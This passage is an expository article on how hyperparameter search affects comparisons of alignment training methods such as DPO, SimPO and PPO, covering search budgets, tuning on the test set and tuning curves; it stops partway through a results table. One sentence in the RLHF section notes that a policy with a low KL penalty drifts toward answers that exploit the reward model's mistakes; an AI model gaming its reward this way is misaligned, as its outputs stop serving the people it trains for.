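# Hyperparameter tuning and fair comparison of alignment training methods

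## Alignment training methods, their hyperparameters and how they are compared

Alignment training adjusts a pretrained language model so that its answers suit the people who use it. Researchers keep proposing new methods, and the usual evidence for one is a table in which it scores higher than existing methods, its baselines. These scores depend on each method's hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training begins. If the new method got a longer or more careful search for good settings than the baselines did, some of its lead may come from the search rather than the method.

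### From demonstrations to preference losses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on examples of good answers. For a prompt $x$ and a good answer $y$, training raises $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the log probability that the model $\pi_\theta$ (the "policy") gives to that answer. Most of the methods below start from an SFT model. Even for SFT, the right settings are not obvious. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the SFT models overfitted on validation loss after one epoch (one pass through the data), but training for more epochs still improved human ratings.

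Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds two steps. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model $r(x,y)$ to give the preferred answer the higher score. Then an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) has the policy write answers, scores them with the reward model and makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity it maximizes is

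$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. If $\beta$ is very low, the policy drifts towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, and if $\beta$ is very high, the policy hardly changes.

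Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, rests on the fact that the objective above has a known best policy, and one can solve the formula for that policy backwards to get the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

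Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over every possible answer. However, the standard model of preferences (Bradley-Terry) uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to one prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What is left is a loss that developers can minimize directly on a file of preference pairs. Write $h(y)$ for the log ratio of an answer, its log probability under the policy minus its log probability under the reference model. The loss on one pair is then

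$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big),$$

and training minimizes its average over the dataset. Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each log ratio tells how much more probable an answer has become since training began, and $\beta$ times that ratio acts as an implicit reward. A small $\beta$ lets the policy travel further from the reference before the loss levels off.

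Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed two things. They dropped the reference model and used the average log probability per token as the reward, and they required the preferred answer to win by a margin. With $a(y)$ for that average, which is $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ divided by the number of tokens in the answer, the loss on one pair is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)] - \gamma\big),$$

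where $\gamma$ is the target margin. The other symbols are as in DPO, though $\beta$ no longer does the same job. DPO's $\beta$ multiplies a sum over all tokens and SimPO's an average, so in a 200-token answer a SimPO $\beta$ of 2.0 gives each token the same weight as a DPO $\beta$ of 0.01.

Four other methods are common. IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, which pulls the gap between the two log ratios towards a fixed target. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) works on single answers marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) trains on the SFT loss plus a term that contrasts the odds of the two answers, and uses no reference model. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method like PPO, but it samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward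 with the group's average.

### The settings somebody has to choose

The values below are the ones Meng and colleagues worked with, except in the PPO row, which comes from the DPO paper.

| Hyperparameter | What it sets | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Size of each update to the weights | 3e-7 to 1e-6 |
| Batch size | Preference pairs per update | 32, 64 and 128 tried, 128 kept |
| Epochs | Passes through the dataset | 1, 2 and 3 tried, 1 kept |
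| Beta in DPO | Scale of the log ratios | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Beta in SimPO | Scale of the average log probability | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| Gamma in SimPO | Margin by which the preferred answer must win | 0.3 to 1.6 |
| KL coefficient in PPO | Price of moving away from the reference | varied through a KL target of 3 to 12 |
| Sampling temperature | Randomness of the answers at evaluation | 0.5 to 0.9 |

Hyperparameters can matter more than the choice of method. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers. The model scored 38.8 at 4e-7, 44.6 at 5e-7, and 53.7 at 1e-6. DPO scored 48.2 in the same setup, so SimPO beat it only at the highest of these learning rates. On Gemma-2-9B, however, the same researchers found that the learning rate made very little difference.

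The margin deserves a look too, since it is a hyperparameter that DPO does not have. With Mistral-7B as the base model, SimPO scored 21.5 against DPO's 15.1, and with gamma set to zero it fell to 16.8. Most of the lead in that setting therefore hangs on a tuned number. (Adding a margin to DPO brought it only to 15.2, so this is not a trick that works for any loss.)

Other groups report similar sensitivity. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, varied DPO's beta on Mistral-7B and found that only 0.01 worked fairly well. Some other values left the model worse than the SFT model it started from. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, found that SimPO's scores were unstable as gamma changed. Both groups were proposing methods meant to need less tuning, so they had a reason to look for this sensitivity. Xiao and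 colleagues describe their own method as free of hyperparameters, but they mean only the loss function, and the method still has a learning rate and a batch size.

Good hyperparameter values do not carry over from one method to another. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned eight preference losses on Llama 3.1 8B. They got their best results with a beta of 0.003 for DPO, 0.001 for IPO, 0.5 for their version of ORPO with an added beta, and 1.0 for SimPO. Good values don't carry over between tasks either. For summarizing Reddit posts with a 3B model, DPO's best beta was 0.05.

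Unlike the other hyperparameters, sampling temperature applies only after training, when the finished model writes its test answers, but it can still determine the outcome of a comparison. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarization experiment, DPO at temperature 0 won about 61% of comparisons against human-written summaries, while PPO won 57%, its best result at any temperature. At high temperatures, PPO could fall to the level of the untrained base model while DPO declined much less, so testing only at those temperatures would have shown a far larger gap.

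### Grid search and random search

A configuration is a choice of value for each of a method's hyperparameters, and a trial is one training run with one configuration, followed by its evaluation. In a grid search, researchers list a few values for each hyperparameter and run every combination, so the number of trials multiplies with each added hyperparameter. For most methods, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of beta with four learning rates, or at least 24 trials. Each trial took three to six hours on eight GPUs, so a 24-trial grid takes 24 to 48 GPU-days for one method on one base model. Their whole study used about 651 GPU-days.

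Researchers often tune hyperparameters in stages to save trials. Meng and colleagues first chose the batch size and number of epochs in preliminary experiments, then kept them fixed for all methods while searching the learning rate and the hyperparameters in each loss. This assumes that the best batch size doesn't depend on the settings searched later.

Random search draws each configuration at random from chosen ranges. It has an advantage over grid search when one hyperparameter matters much more than another. In sixteen trials, a four-by-four grid tests only four learning rates, while random search tests sixteen.

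Neither kind of search can find a value outside the search space, the set of configurations it is allowed to try. Meng and colleagues tried DPO with betas of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Gorbatovski and colleagues later found a best beta of 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B, which is lower than all three. The base models differ, so this doesn't prove that the earlier DPO runs were weak, but it does show how much a result can depend on the range of values searched.

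### A typical results table

Most papers on preference losses follow one pattern. The authors take one base model and one preference dataset (very often UltraFeedback), train the model once with each method, and print one row per method. These are some of the rows that Meng and colleagues report for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from an earlier round of experiments than the learning-rate figures above:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) and standard deviation | Arena-Hard (%) and 95% interval |
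|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 25.3 ± 1.3 | 22.3 (20.3 to 23.9) |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 27.4 ± 1.3 | 25.8 (23.8 to 27.4) |
| KTO | 33.1 | 31.8 ± 1.4 | 26.4 (24.3 to 28.7) |
| IPO | 35.6 | 35.6 ± 1.4 | 30.5 (28.4 to 32.8) |
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 ± 1.4 | 32.6 (30.3 to 34.8) |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 40.5 ± 1.4 | 33.8 (32.0 to 35.9) |

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo acts as judge and chooses between the tested model's answer and its own. The win rate is the share of questions on which it chooses the tested model's answer. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it as a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the question, the model and the difference in length, and is then used to estimate the win rate at equal length. The correction raised the benchmark's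 rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval's regression can estimate how length affects a model's win rate only if that model's answers vary in length, and that AlpacaEval does not check whether they do.

Arena-Hard has 500 harder, more technical prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each model's answers against those of an older GPT-4. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 90.8% agreement with Chatbot Arena and better separation between models than MT-Bench, an older set of 80 questions. MT-Bench also separated models poorly in Meng and colleagues' experiments, where all the methods trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored between 6.7 and 7.0 out of 10 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and the starting model scored 6.9. However, the Arena-Hard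 win rates in these papers are not corrected for length, which can change which method wins. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, a loss called CPO beat SimPO on Arena-Hard by 22.6 to 21.0 with answers about 50% longer, but lost by 23.8 to 32.1 on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score.

At the top of the table, SimPO leads DPO by 4.4 points on the length-controlled score, 2.6 on the raw win rate and 1.2 on Arena-Hard. On Arena-Hard, each method's score lies inside the other's interval. The 2.6-point lead in raw win rate is weak evidence, because the error of the difference is about 2 points if the two win rates' errors are independent. These error figures cover only the variation due to the choice of test questions. They don't include how much a score would change if the model were trained again with another seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices), and they don't account for how many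 configurations each row was picked from.

### Where unequal treatment enters

Researchers tune a new alignment method throughout its development. When a run scores poorly, they change the loss or the learning rate and run it again. Few of these trials appear in the paper, but by the end the researchers know very well which settings suit their method. They usually add the baselines late, with the settings from the original papers or a small grid around them, and they lack the experience with those methods to recognize a bad run as readily.

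None of this requires bad faith. Researchers who expect their new method to beat DPO have little reason to suspect a bad learning rate when the DPO run scores five points lower, but they would look for a bug if the new method scored five points below DPO. Because they investigate only the surprising results, they fix more faults in the new method than in the baseline. Incentives also discourage tuning the baseline, since extra trials use GPU time and, if they succeed, shrink the gain that the researchers can report.

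The new method can also be the one that is tuned too little. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that they had not meaningfully tuned DPO's beta for summarization, while in their experiment on generating positive film reviews they modified an existing PPO implementation and tuned it further. DPO's summarization scores were, if anything, too low, but that doesn't show how close PPO was to its best.

Meng and colleagues suspected that earlier work had reported weak baselines because it underestimated tuning. To avoid this, they searched learning rates separately for every method and got outside help with the KTO and CPO runs. For one base model, they also chose the test temperature with DPO and then used it for all methods. Even so, their published grid has twelve combinations of beta and gamma for SimPO and three values of beta for DPO. When they later retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on better-labelled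 data, they ran SimPO with a beta of 10 and a gamma of 3, both far outside that grid, and the appendix on the new runs lists new loss settings only for SimPO.

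## How a larger search makes a method look better

Researchers who search over configurations report the best score they find. The best score from many trials is usually higher than the best from a few, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### The best of n trials

Suppose researchers draw each configuration at random, and let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single trial scores $y$ or less. The best of $n$ trials scores $y$ or less only if every one of them does. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

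$$P\big(\max(Y_1,\dots,Y_n)\le y\big)=F(y)^n.$$

Unless $y$ is the highest possible score, $F(y)$ is less than 1, and raising it to a higher power makes it smaller. With more trials, the best score is therefore less likely to stay below any given level, so its expected value rises.

Now take two methods that differ only in name. The scores of both follow the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected best score depends on the number of trials as follows:

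| Trials | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | In points above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 3.8 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 4.9 |
| 24 | 1.95 | 5.8 |
| 48 | 2.23 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 |

If two equally good methods get 12 and 48 trials, the one with 48 will lead by 1.8 points on average. It will also come out ahead in 80% of such comparisons, because each of the 60 trials is equally likely to have the top score and 48 of them belong to that method. The 80% figure holds for any continuous distribution that the two methods share, not just the normal distribution.

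The gain from extra trials shrinks quickly. Going from 3 trials to 12 adds about 2.4 points, while going from 12 to 48 adds 1.8 and takes four times as many extra runs. Comparisons are therefore most distorted when the baseline got only a few trials.

Real searches differ from this picture in ways that mostly make the effect smaller. Neighbouring configurations tend to score alike. A learning rate of 5e-7 gives nearly the same model as 6e-7, so a grid with both has fewer independent draws than trials. Scores also have a ceiling, set by the model's size and training data. If scores are spread evenly between a floor and a ceiling, with the same standard deviation of 3 points, the gap between 12 and 48 trials falls from 1.8 points to 0.6.

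A search that is too small can also cause the opposite error, making a good method look useless. If only one configuration in twenty works at all, a search of 12 trials finds a working one 46% of the time, and a search of 48 finds one 91% of the time.

### Better configurations and lucky evaluations

A trial's score depends on how good the configuration is and on noise from the seed, the test questions and the judge. Picking the highest score selects for both quality and luck, so the winning configuration is usually a good one that also had some luck. Anybody who trains with the same settings will get the gain from the better configuration, but that gain doesn't show that the method is better than a baseline with fewer trials. The gain from luck disappears when somebody retrains the model or tests it on fresh questions.

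If quality and noise are independent and both normal, the expected gain splits between them in proportion to their variances. The raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates in the SimPO experiments have a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is a variance of about 2, out of a total variance of 9 in the example. Luck would then account for about 0.4 of the 1.8 points and better configurations for the other 1.4. The luck of the questions probably contributes less than 0.4, because all configurations answer the same 805 questions and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the others. Noise from seeds adds to the part due to luck.

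The standard way to remove the luck is to choose the configuration on one set of questions, the validation set, and report its score on another, the test set. The score used to choose the configuration is called the selection metric. AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench each have only one set of questions, so researchers who choose a configuration by its score on one of these benchmarks and then report that score are tuning on the test set.

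Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much such tuning inflates results. They tested eight models on each of five classification benchmarks, two with images or simple signals and three with text, and made 30 runs for each model on each benchmark. In each run, they split the data afresh into training, validation and test sets, trained the model with 30 random configurations, and scored all 30 trained models on both the validation and test sets. They then compared the test accuracy of the model that did best on validation with that of the model that did best on the test set. Both came from the same 30 models, so only the selection rule differed. In total, they trained 36,000 models, which took about 8,000 GPU-hours.

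| Benchmark | Average gain from tuning on the test set, by model (points) | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.08 to 0.18 | 48% |
| CoLA (grammatical or not) | 0.20 to 0.85 | 20% |
| MNIST-1D (digits as signals) | 0.72 to 1.56 | 41% |
| MRPC (paraphrase or not) | 0.99 to 1.58 | 13% |
| RTE (does one text imply another) | 1.26 to 2.81 | 26% |

In nearly all the runs with no gain, the same configuration won on both sets. For 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, the average gain was smaller than the standard deviation of the model's test accuracy from run to run. The models' ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks. On each of the other two, one pair of adjacent models swapped places, with a difference well within the noise. When the researchers tested the chosen CIFAR-10 configurations on 2,000 new images, the two selection rules gave equally good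 models to within the noise, as one would expect if the gain was luck.

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set does little harm to a ranking as long as researchers do it for all models. On MRPC, DeBERTa-v3-small beat RoBERTa-base by 86.2 to 86.0 when both were tuned on validation data, and by 87.2 to 87.1 when both were tuned on test data. If RoBERTa-base alone had been tuned on test data, it would have won by 87.1 to 86.2. The conclusion therefore doesn't apply when researchers tune a new method on the benchmark and run the baselines with settings from elsewhere.

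Every model also got the same 30 trials, so the experiment doesn't cover unequal search. A check on one model with 100 trials gave similar results. The search was random and ignored earlier results, so a researcher who adjusts settings after each look at the test score could overfit more. It is also unclear how well accuracy on labelled examples stands in for a judge model's verdicts. The size of the test set probably matters more than the type of task. The gains were largest on RTE, which had about 509 test examples per run, and AlpacaEval 2, with 805 questions, is much closer in size to RTE than to CIFAR-10. An inflation of about a point would be unsurprising on AlpacaEval 2, and many papers on preference losses report leads not much larger than that.

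### The search behind SimPO

Meng and colleagues published the search ranges for their SimPO experiments, which many researchers don't. They searched 4 learning rates for every method and also tuned the settings in each method's loss. DPO had 3 betas, while SimPO had 2 betas and 6 margins. If they ran every combination, they tried 12 configurations of DPO and 48 of SimPO.

Two other baselines had searches at least that large. R-DPO is DPO with an added term that discourages long answers. SLiC-HF is an older loss that asks for a fixed gap between the log probabilities of the two answers and adds an SFT term. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and "Base" and "Instruct" refer to the kind of model that training started from:

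| Method | Configurations | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama-3 Base | Llama-3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12 | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| R-DPO | 48 | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 64 | 10.9 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 26.9 |
| SimPO | 48 | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO leads DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points. Under the normal model above, for the larger search alone to produce that lead, the scores of different configurations would need a standard deviation of 6 to 11 points. In the later experiments, SimPO's score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct differed by 15 points between the lowest and highest learning rates, so the size of the lead isn't enough to tell whether the larger search produced all of it.

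The number of configurations alone does not explain SimPO's lead. R-DPO had as many as SimPO but trailed it by 3.6 to 4.8 points, and SLiC-HF had the most of all and did badly. R-DPO also had four times as many configurations as DPO and a nearly identical loss, but it beat DPO by only 0.75 points on average and lost to it on Llama-3 Base. Extra configurations seem to have helped little in these experiments, at least for losses of the DPO family.

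*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) gives a rule for such cases. If a method with a small search budget beats one with a large budget, more search for the winner cannot overturn the result. If the method with the large budget wins, the cause may be the method, the budget or both. By this rule, budget does not undermine SimPO's win over SLiC-HF, which had a larger budget, or over R-DPO, which had an equal one. SimPO's win over DPO is ambiguous because DPO had a smaller budget.

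The number of configurations doesn't measure how well the search ranges were chosen. The two betas listed for SimPO are 2.0 and 2.5, while those for DPO span a factor of ten and R-DPO's length coefficient spans a factor of twenty. Nobody would search only between 2.0 and 2.5 for a new loss without having tried other values first, so the published ranges probably leave out some earlier exploration. Meng and colleagues give direct evidence of this in a footnote, where they report that a beta of 10 did better in some setups, including Llama-3 Instruct, though the reported run for that setup used 2.5.

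Such exploration can help as much as a larger search budget. If researchers already know which quarter of the search space is best, 12 random draws from that quarter do about as well as 48 from the whole space. SimPO's 48 configurations may therefore have been more effective than R-DPO's 48. But DPO's range also came from the experience of the many people who had used DPO before, and nobody has counted their trials either.

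For Llama-3 Base, Meng and colleagues chose the shared test temperature by trying five values with DPO, which favoured DPO. SimPO's lead over DPO is smallest in that setup, at 3.8 points, but with only four setups this could easily be chance.

Meng and colleagues write that they tuned every baseline thoroughly and report the best performance, but they don't name the metric they used to choose configurations in either the main text or the implementation appendix. If they used the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, all the numbers in the table are somewhat too high, probably most of all for the methods with the most configurations.

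Arena-Hard offers a partial check, since luck on AlpacaEval 2's questions would not help on a different set. The SimPO models also beat the R-DPO models on Arena-Hard in all four setups, by 0.7 to 8.6 points. Only the smallest lead, on Llama-3 Instruct, is clearly within the noise. However, GPT-4 Turbo judges both benchmarks, so a configuration that happens to suit its biases would score well on both. Other groups have since run SimPO with their own settings, which is a stronger test than any reanalysis of the original grid search.

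The published evidence is hard to sum up in one number, but I think most of SimPO's lead over R-DPO in these setups is too large and too consistent to come from a lucky choice of hyperparameters.

### Tuning curves

A table gives each method's score for one number of tuning trials, and the ranking might have been different with more or fewer. A tuning curve plots each method's expected best score against the number of trials, so a reader can see which method leads after 5, 20 or 50 trials and whether the scores were still rising when the search stopped.

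One could estimate such a curve by repeating the whole search many times, at great cost. Dodge and colleagues found a way to get it from a single random search. Say that the search had $N$ trials, and sort their scores from lowest to highest, $v_{(1)}$ to $v_{(N)}$. A share $i/N$ of the trials scored $v_{(i)}$ or less, which is an estimate of $F$ at that point. Raising it to the power $n$ gives the distribution of the best of $n$, and the expected best is then

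$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right].$$

The bracketed term is the estimated probability that $v_{(i)}$ is the best score among $n$ trials. For example, if four trials score 40, 42, 43 and 47, the formula gives their average, 43, for $n=1$. For $n=2$, the weights on these scores are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the expected best score is 44.4. Computing the curve requires no trials beyond the search itself, but the curve ends at $N$, and Dodge and colleagues make no claim about larger values of $n$.

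They showed with several examples that which method does better can depend on the number of trials. In one, they ran 50 random trials for each of two classifiers that rate the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression, the simpler of the two, had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 trials. Beyond that, a neural network was ahead, and at 50 trials it had 40.5% against 39.8% for logistic regression.

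In another example, which resembles a typical alignment paper, the researchers who built the SciTail dataset compared their new model, DGEM, with three baselines and found that DGEM scored highest. Dodge and colleagues searched all four models again and estimated how many trials each needed for its expected best score to match the published one. The simplest baseline needed 2 trials and DGEM needed 20, which suggests that DGEM had originally received more tuning than the baselines. With larger budgets, every model did substantially better than its published score, and which model scored highest depended on the budget. The figures depend on the search ranges that Dodge and colleagues chose, because the original researchers hadn't published theirs.

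*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the formula is biased and tends to give too low a value. For the four scores above, it gives 45.7 at $n=4$, although the best score was 47, because it allows the same trial to be drawn more than once. The paper derives an unbiased alternative, which amounts to averaging the best score over all subsets of $n$ different trials. It gives 44.8 for two trials and 47 for four.

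Neither estimator includes a measure of its own uncertainty, so a researcher with one sample of trials cannot tell that another might rank the methods differently. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, took data from about 150 random trials for each of two text classifiers, an LSTM and a plainer network, and drew samples of 25 trials from it. In one sample, the formula of Dodge and colleagues put the LSTM ahead after 20 trials and that of Tang and colleagues put it ahead after 13. In another, both formulas put the LSTM behind at every budget.

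Lourie and colleagues therefore worked out confidence bands for the curve. They compute upper and lower limits for $F$ using only the ranks of the observed scores, then raise both limits to the power $n$. The bands make no assumption about the shape of $F$. The median curve gives the score that half of all searches would beat, and if the scores are continuous, 80% confidence bands contain the whole median curve 80% of the time. For the two classifiers, the bands overlap, so 25 trials are too few to decide between them. For two versions of a language model called DeBERTa, with 48 trials each, the bands do not overlap, and the newer version scores higher at every budget.

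Lourie and colleagues found that bounding the first $n$ points of a tuning curve from above at 80% confidence takes about $6.25n$ trials. A confidence band therefore requires about 75 trials for a budget of 12, and about 300 for a budget of 48. In the experiments of Gorbatovski and colleagues, each trial took one to two GPU-days, so a band for a budget of 12 would take 75 to 150 GPU-days for one method on one base model. Few researchers studying preference losses could use that much compute at the 7B or 8B scale, but it would be feasible with smaller models.

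The estimators and the bands also require the trials to be independent draws from one distribution, as in random search. Most alignment papers use grids or tune by hand, so their trials don't meet this requirement.

### The choice of search space

Giving each method the same number of trials does not make a comparison neutral, because someone still has to choose the search ranges. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that this limits every method of comparison based on tuning effort, since any model will tune faster if its search space is small enough. They chose their own ranges by intuition and experience.

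Cooper and colleagues (2021) argue in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us* that two equally defensible choices of search space can lead to opposite conclusions about which of two methods is better. Two teams could each search honestly and report their results correctly yet disagree, and a reader of only one paper would have no reason to doubt it.

In the later SimPO runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a slightly wider learning-rate range was enough to change which method won, since SimPO beat DPO only at the highest rate. Researchers who stopped at 5e-7 would have reported that DPO wins by 3.6 points, while those who went up to 1e-6 would have reported that SimPO wins by 5.5. Both ranges are reasonable for preference optimization, and running more trials below 5e-7 would not have brought the first result closer to the second.

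A conclusion is therefore less reliable if other reasonable search ranges would change it. When the best value found is at the edge of its range, a better one may lie just outside. In the example, SimPO's winning score came from a learning rate of 1e-6, the highest in the published search, so it might not be the best score SimPO can reach.

### How many trials a stable ranking needs

Nobody has measured on a large scale how rankings of alignment methods change with the number of trials, but there are good data from a neighbouring field. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that learn to control robots or play Atari games from recorded behaviour, without practising in the environment. Like preference optimization, these methods train on a fixed dataset. The study compared ten algorithms on 114 datasets, with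 about 200 trials for most pairs of algorithm and dataset, and used nearly a million GPU-hours.

Tuning changed the order of the algorithms. Omi and colleagues also ran original implementations on 49 datasets with the published or closest available settings. The algorithm BCQ ranked above another, IQL, with those settings but below it after tuning. Simple imitation of the recorded behaviour, which often ranks near the bottom in published comparisons, rose to about the middle on the robotics and other continuous-control tasks.

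Omi and colleagues then measured how many trials a smaller search needed to match the results of the full searches. On continuous control, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but agreement with the final ranking grew more slowly. A team could therefore have strong configurations for all its methods and still not know which method is best. On Atari, by contrast, the ranking became fairly stable within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept improving. They recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise.

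By that standard, 12 configurations for DPO are too few, and the 24 or more that Gorbatovski and colleagues ran are about the minimum. I would not apply the number too literally, though. A good search for DPO may need fewer trials, because a preference loss often has only two or three settings that matter, while the algorithms in this study have more. Ranking two losses also takes more trials when they differ by one point than when they differ by ten.

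Omi and colleagues also measured how much scores varied between configurations, and between seeds with the configuration held fixed, for each of 731 pairs of algorithm and dataset. Configurations varied more in 92% of the pairs, and in 83% after the researchers removed outliers. When the search was small, error bars from repeated seeds therefore leave out what is usually the larger source of uncertainty. Researchers who try three values of beta and then train the best one with five seeds can get narrow error bars around a poor configuration.

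Among the best quarter of configurations, however, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Once a search has reached good settings, the differences between their scores are largely noise, and picking the highest score mostly selects for luck. Omi and colleagues therefore averaged the top quarter of configurations for each algorithm. On continuous control, the resulting rankings closely matched those from fresh runs with new seeds. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation where 1 means the same order, was 0.94 on one summary score and 0.83 on another.

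They also tested whether their search ranges were wide enough. If good values lay outside the ranges, the best trials should cluster near the edges. The top tenth of trials was hardly more likely than the rest to have a setting near an edge, with a median difference of 0.1 percentage points across algorithms. Any group that has kept its trial scores can run the same check without running more trials.

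Choosing benchmarks can also work like a search. Omi and colleagues drew 8,000 random subsets of 10 to 20 of their continuous-control datasets and looked for ones that favoured particular algorithms. For each of three algorithms, they found a subset of 10 or 12 datasets on which it came first by a clear margin. Even without this selection, the winner on a random subset differed from the winner on the full set about 25% of the time for subsets of 10 datasets and about 15% of the time for subsets of 20.

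## What equal treatment of methods can mean

Researchers who want to treat methods equally must first decide what to make equal. They can run every method with the same settings, run each with the settings published in its original paper, give each a hyperparameter search of the same size, or tune each until more search no longer helps. All four are reasonable, but the best-performing method can differ between them.

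### Four comparisons of the same two losses

Take two invented losses, A and B, whose only hyperparameter is the learning rate. A's authors published a learning rate of 5e-7 and B's authors published 7e-7. On a new base model, the losses score as follows:

| Learning rate | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 3e-7 | 44 | 36 |
| 5e-7 | 46 | 41 |
| 7e-7 | 45 | 47 |
| 1e-6 | 41 | 49 |

With shared settings, A wins by 5 points at 5e-7 and B wins by 8 at 1e-6. With default settings, B wins by 47 to 46. If each loss gets one trial at a learning rate drawn at random from these four, A leads on average by 44 to 43.25. If each gets two different learning rates, B leads by 47 to 45.3. If each gets all four, B wins by 49 to 46.

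None of these results is wrong, since each comparison answers its own question.

A shared-settings comparison tests which loss is better at one hyperparameter configuration. As in any controlled experiment, if only the loss changes, then the loss caused the difference. The comparison also takes little compute, because each method needs only one configuration. Some things, such as the base model and the preference data, should nearly always be shared. Sharing settings also works well when researchers remove one term from a loss to measure its contribution. However, the result holds only for the chosen configuration, which researchers often choose because one of the methods is known to work there.

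Default settings show what a user gets without tuning. Many users will run a method once with the recommended values, so one can argue that those values are part of the method and that bad recommendations make the method worse. But a method may have no clear default. Meng and colleagues used a different learning rate and a different margin for SimPO in each of their four setups. They generally recommend a beta between 2.0 and 2.5 and a margin between 0.5 and 1.5, so someone with a fifth base model still has to choose values from these ranges.

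An equal-budget comparison measures how well each method performs for a given amount of tuning effort. This is probably the most useful comparison for someone choosing a method, because most people who train models can do some tuning but not much. It also removes the advantage a method gets when its best result is picked from more trials.

Best-against-best comparisons aim to compare the highest performance each method can reach. This matters to a lab that will train one very expensive model and can easily pay for a long hyperparameter search first, and to a researcher who wants to know whether one loss can outperform another when both are tuned as well as possible. Nobody can prove that a search has found the best settings, so in practice researchers stop when the scores level off or the money runs out.

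Most papers mix these approaches. Meng and colleagues, for example, used the same batch size for every method but not the same learning rate. For KTO, they had to choose between a shared optimizer and KTO's default. The KTO paper had used RMSProp, while Meng and colleagues used Adam for every method. A common optimizer removes one difference between the methods, but it also means that KTO is not tested in the setup where it was known to work.

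### Shared and default settings in the oxRL study

In the single-author preprint *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (March 2026), Li set out to compare alignment methods under identical conditions. Li introduces oxRL, a framework in which 51 training algorithms use the same code for loading models, handling data, training and evaluation. The experiments took about 240 training runs and 235 GPU-hours, or roughly $705 at the price Li assumes.

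All the runs started from Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models generated answers to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a school maths dataset, and those answers supplied the preference pairs. Li then tested the trained models on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, where an answer counts only if the final number is right. The scores are cleaner than win rates because they don't depend on a judge model, but maths accuracy is fairly different from what most preference losses are meant to improve.

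Li first compared eight algorithms across model sizes, but did not test every algorithm at every size. The table lists the scores at two sizes for the methods that learn from fixed data. The last column uses a more lenient rule for finding the final number in the model's text.

| Method | 1.5B (%) | 7B (%) | 7B, lenient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
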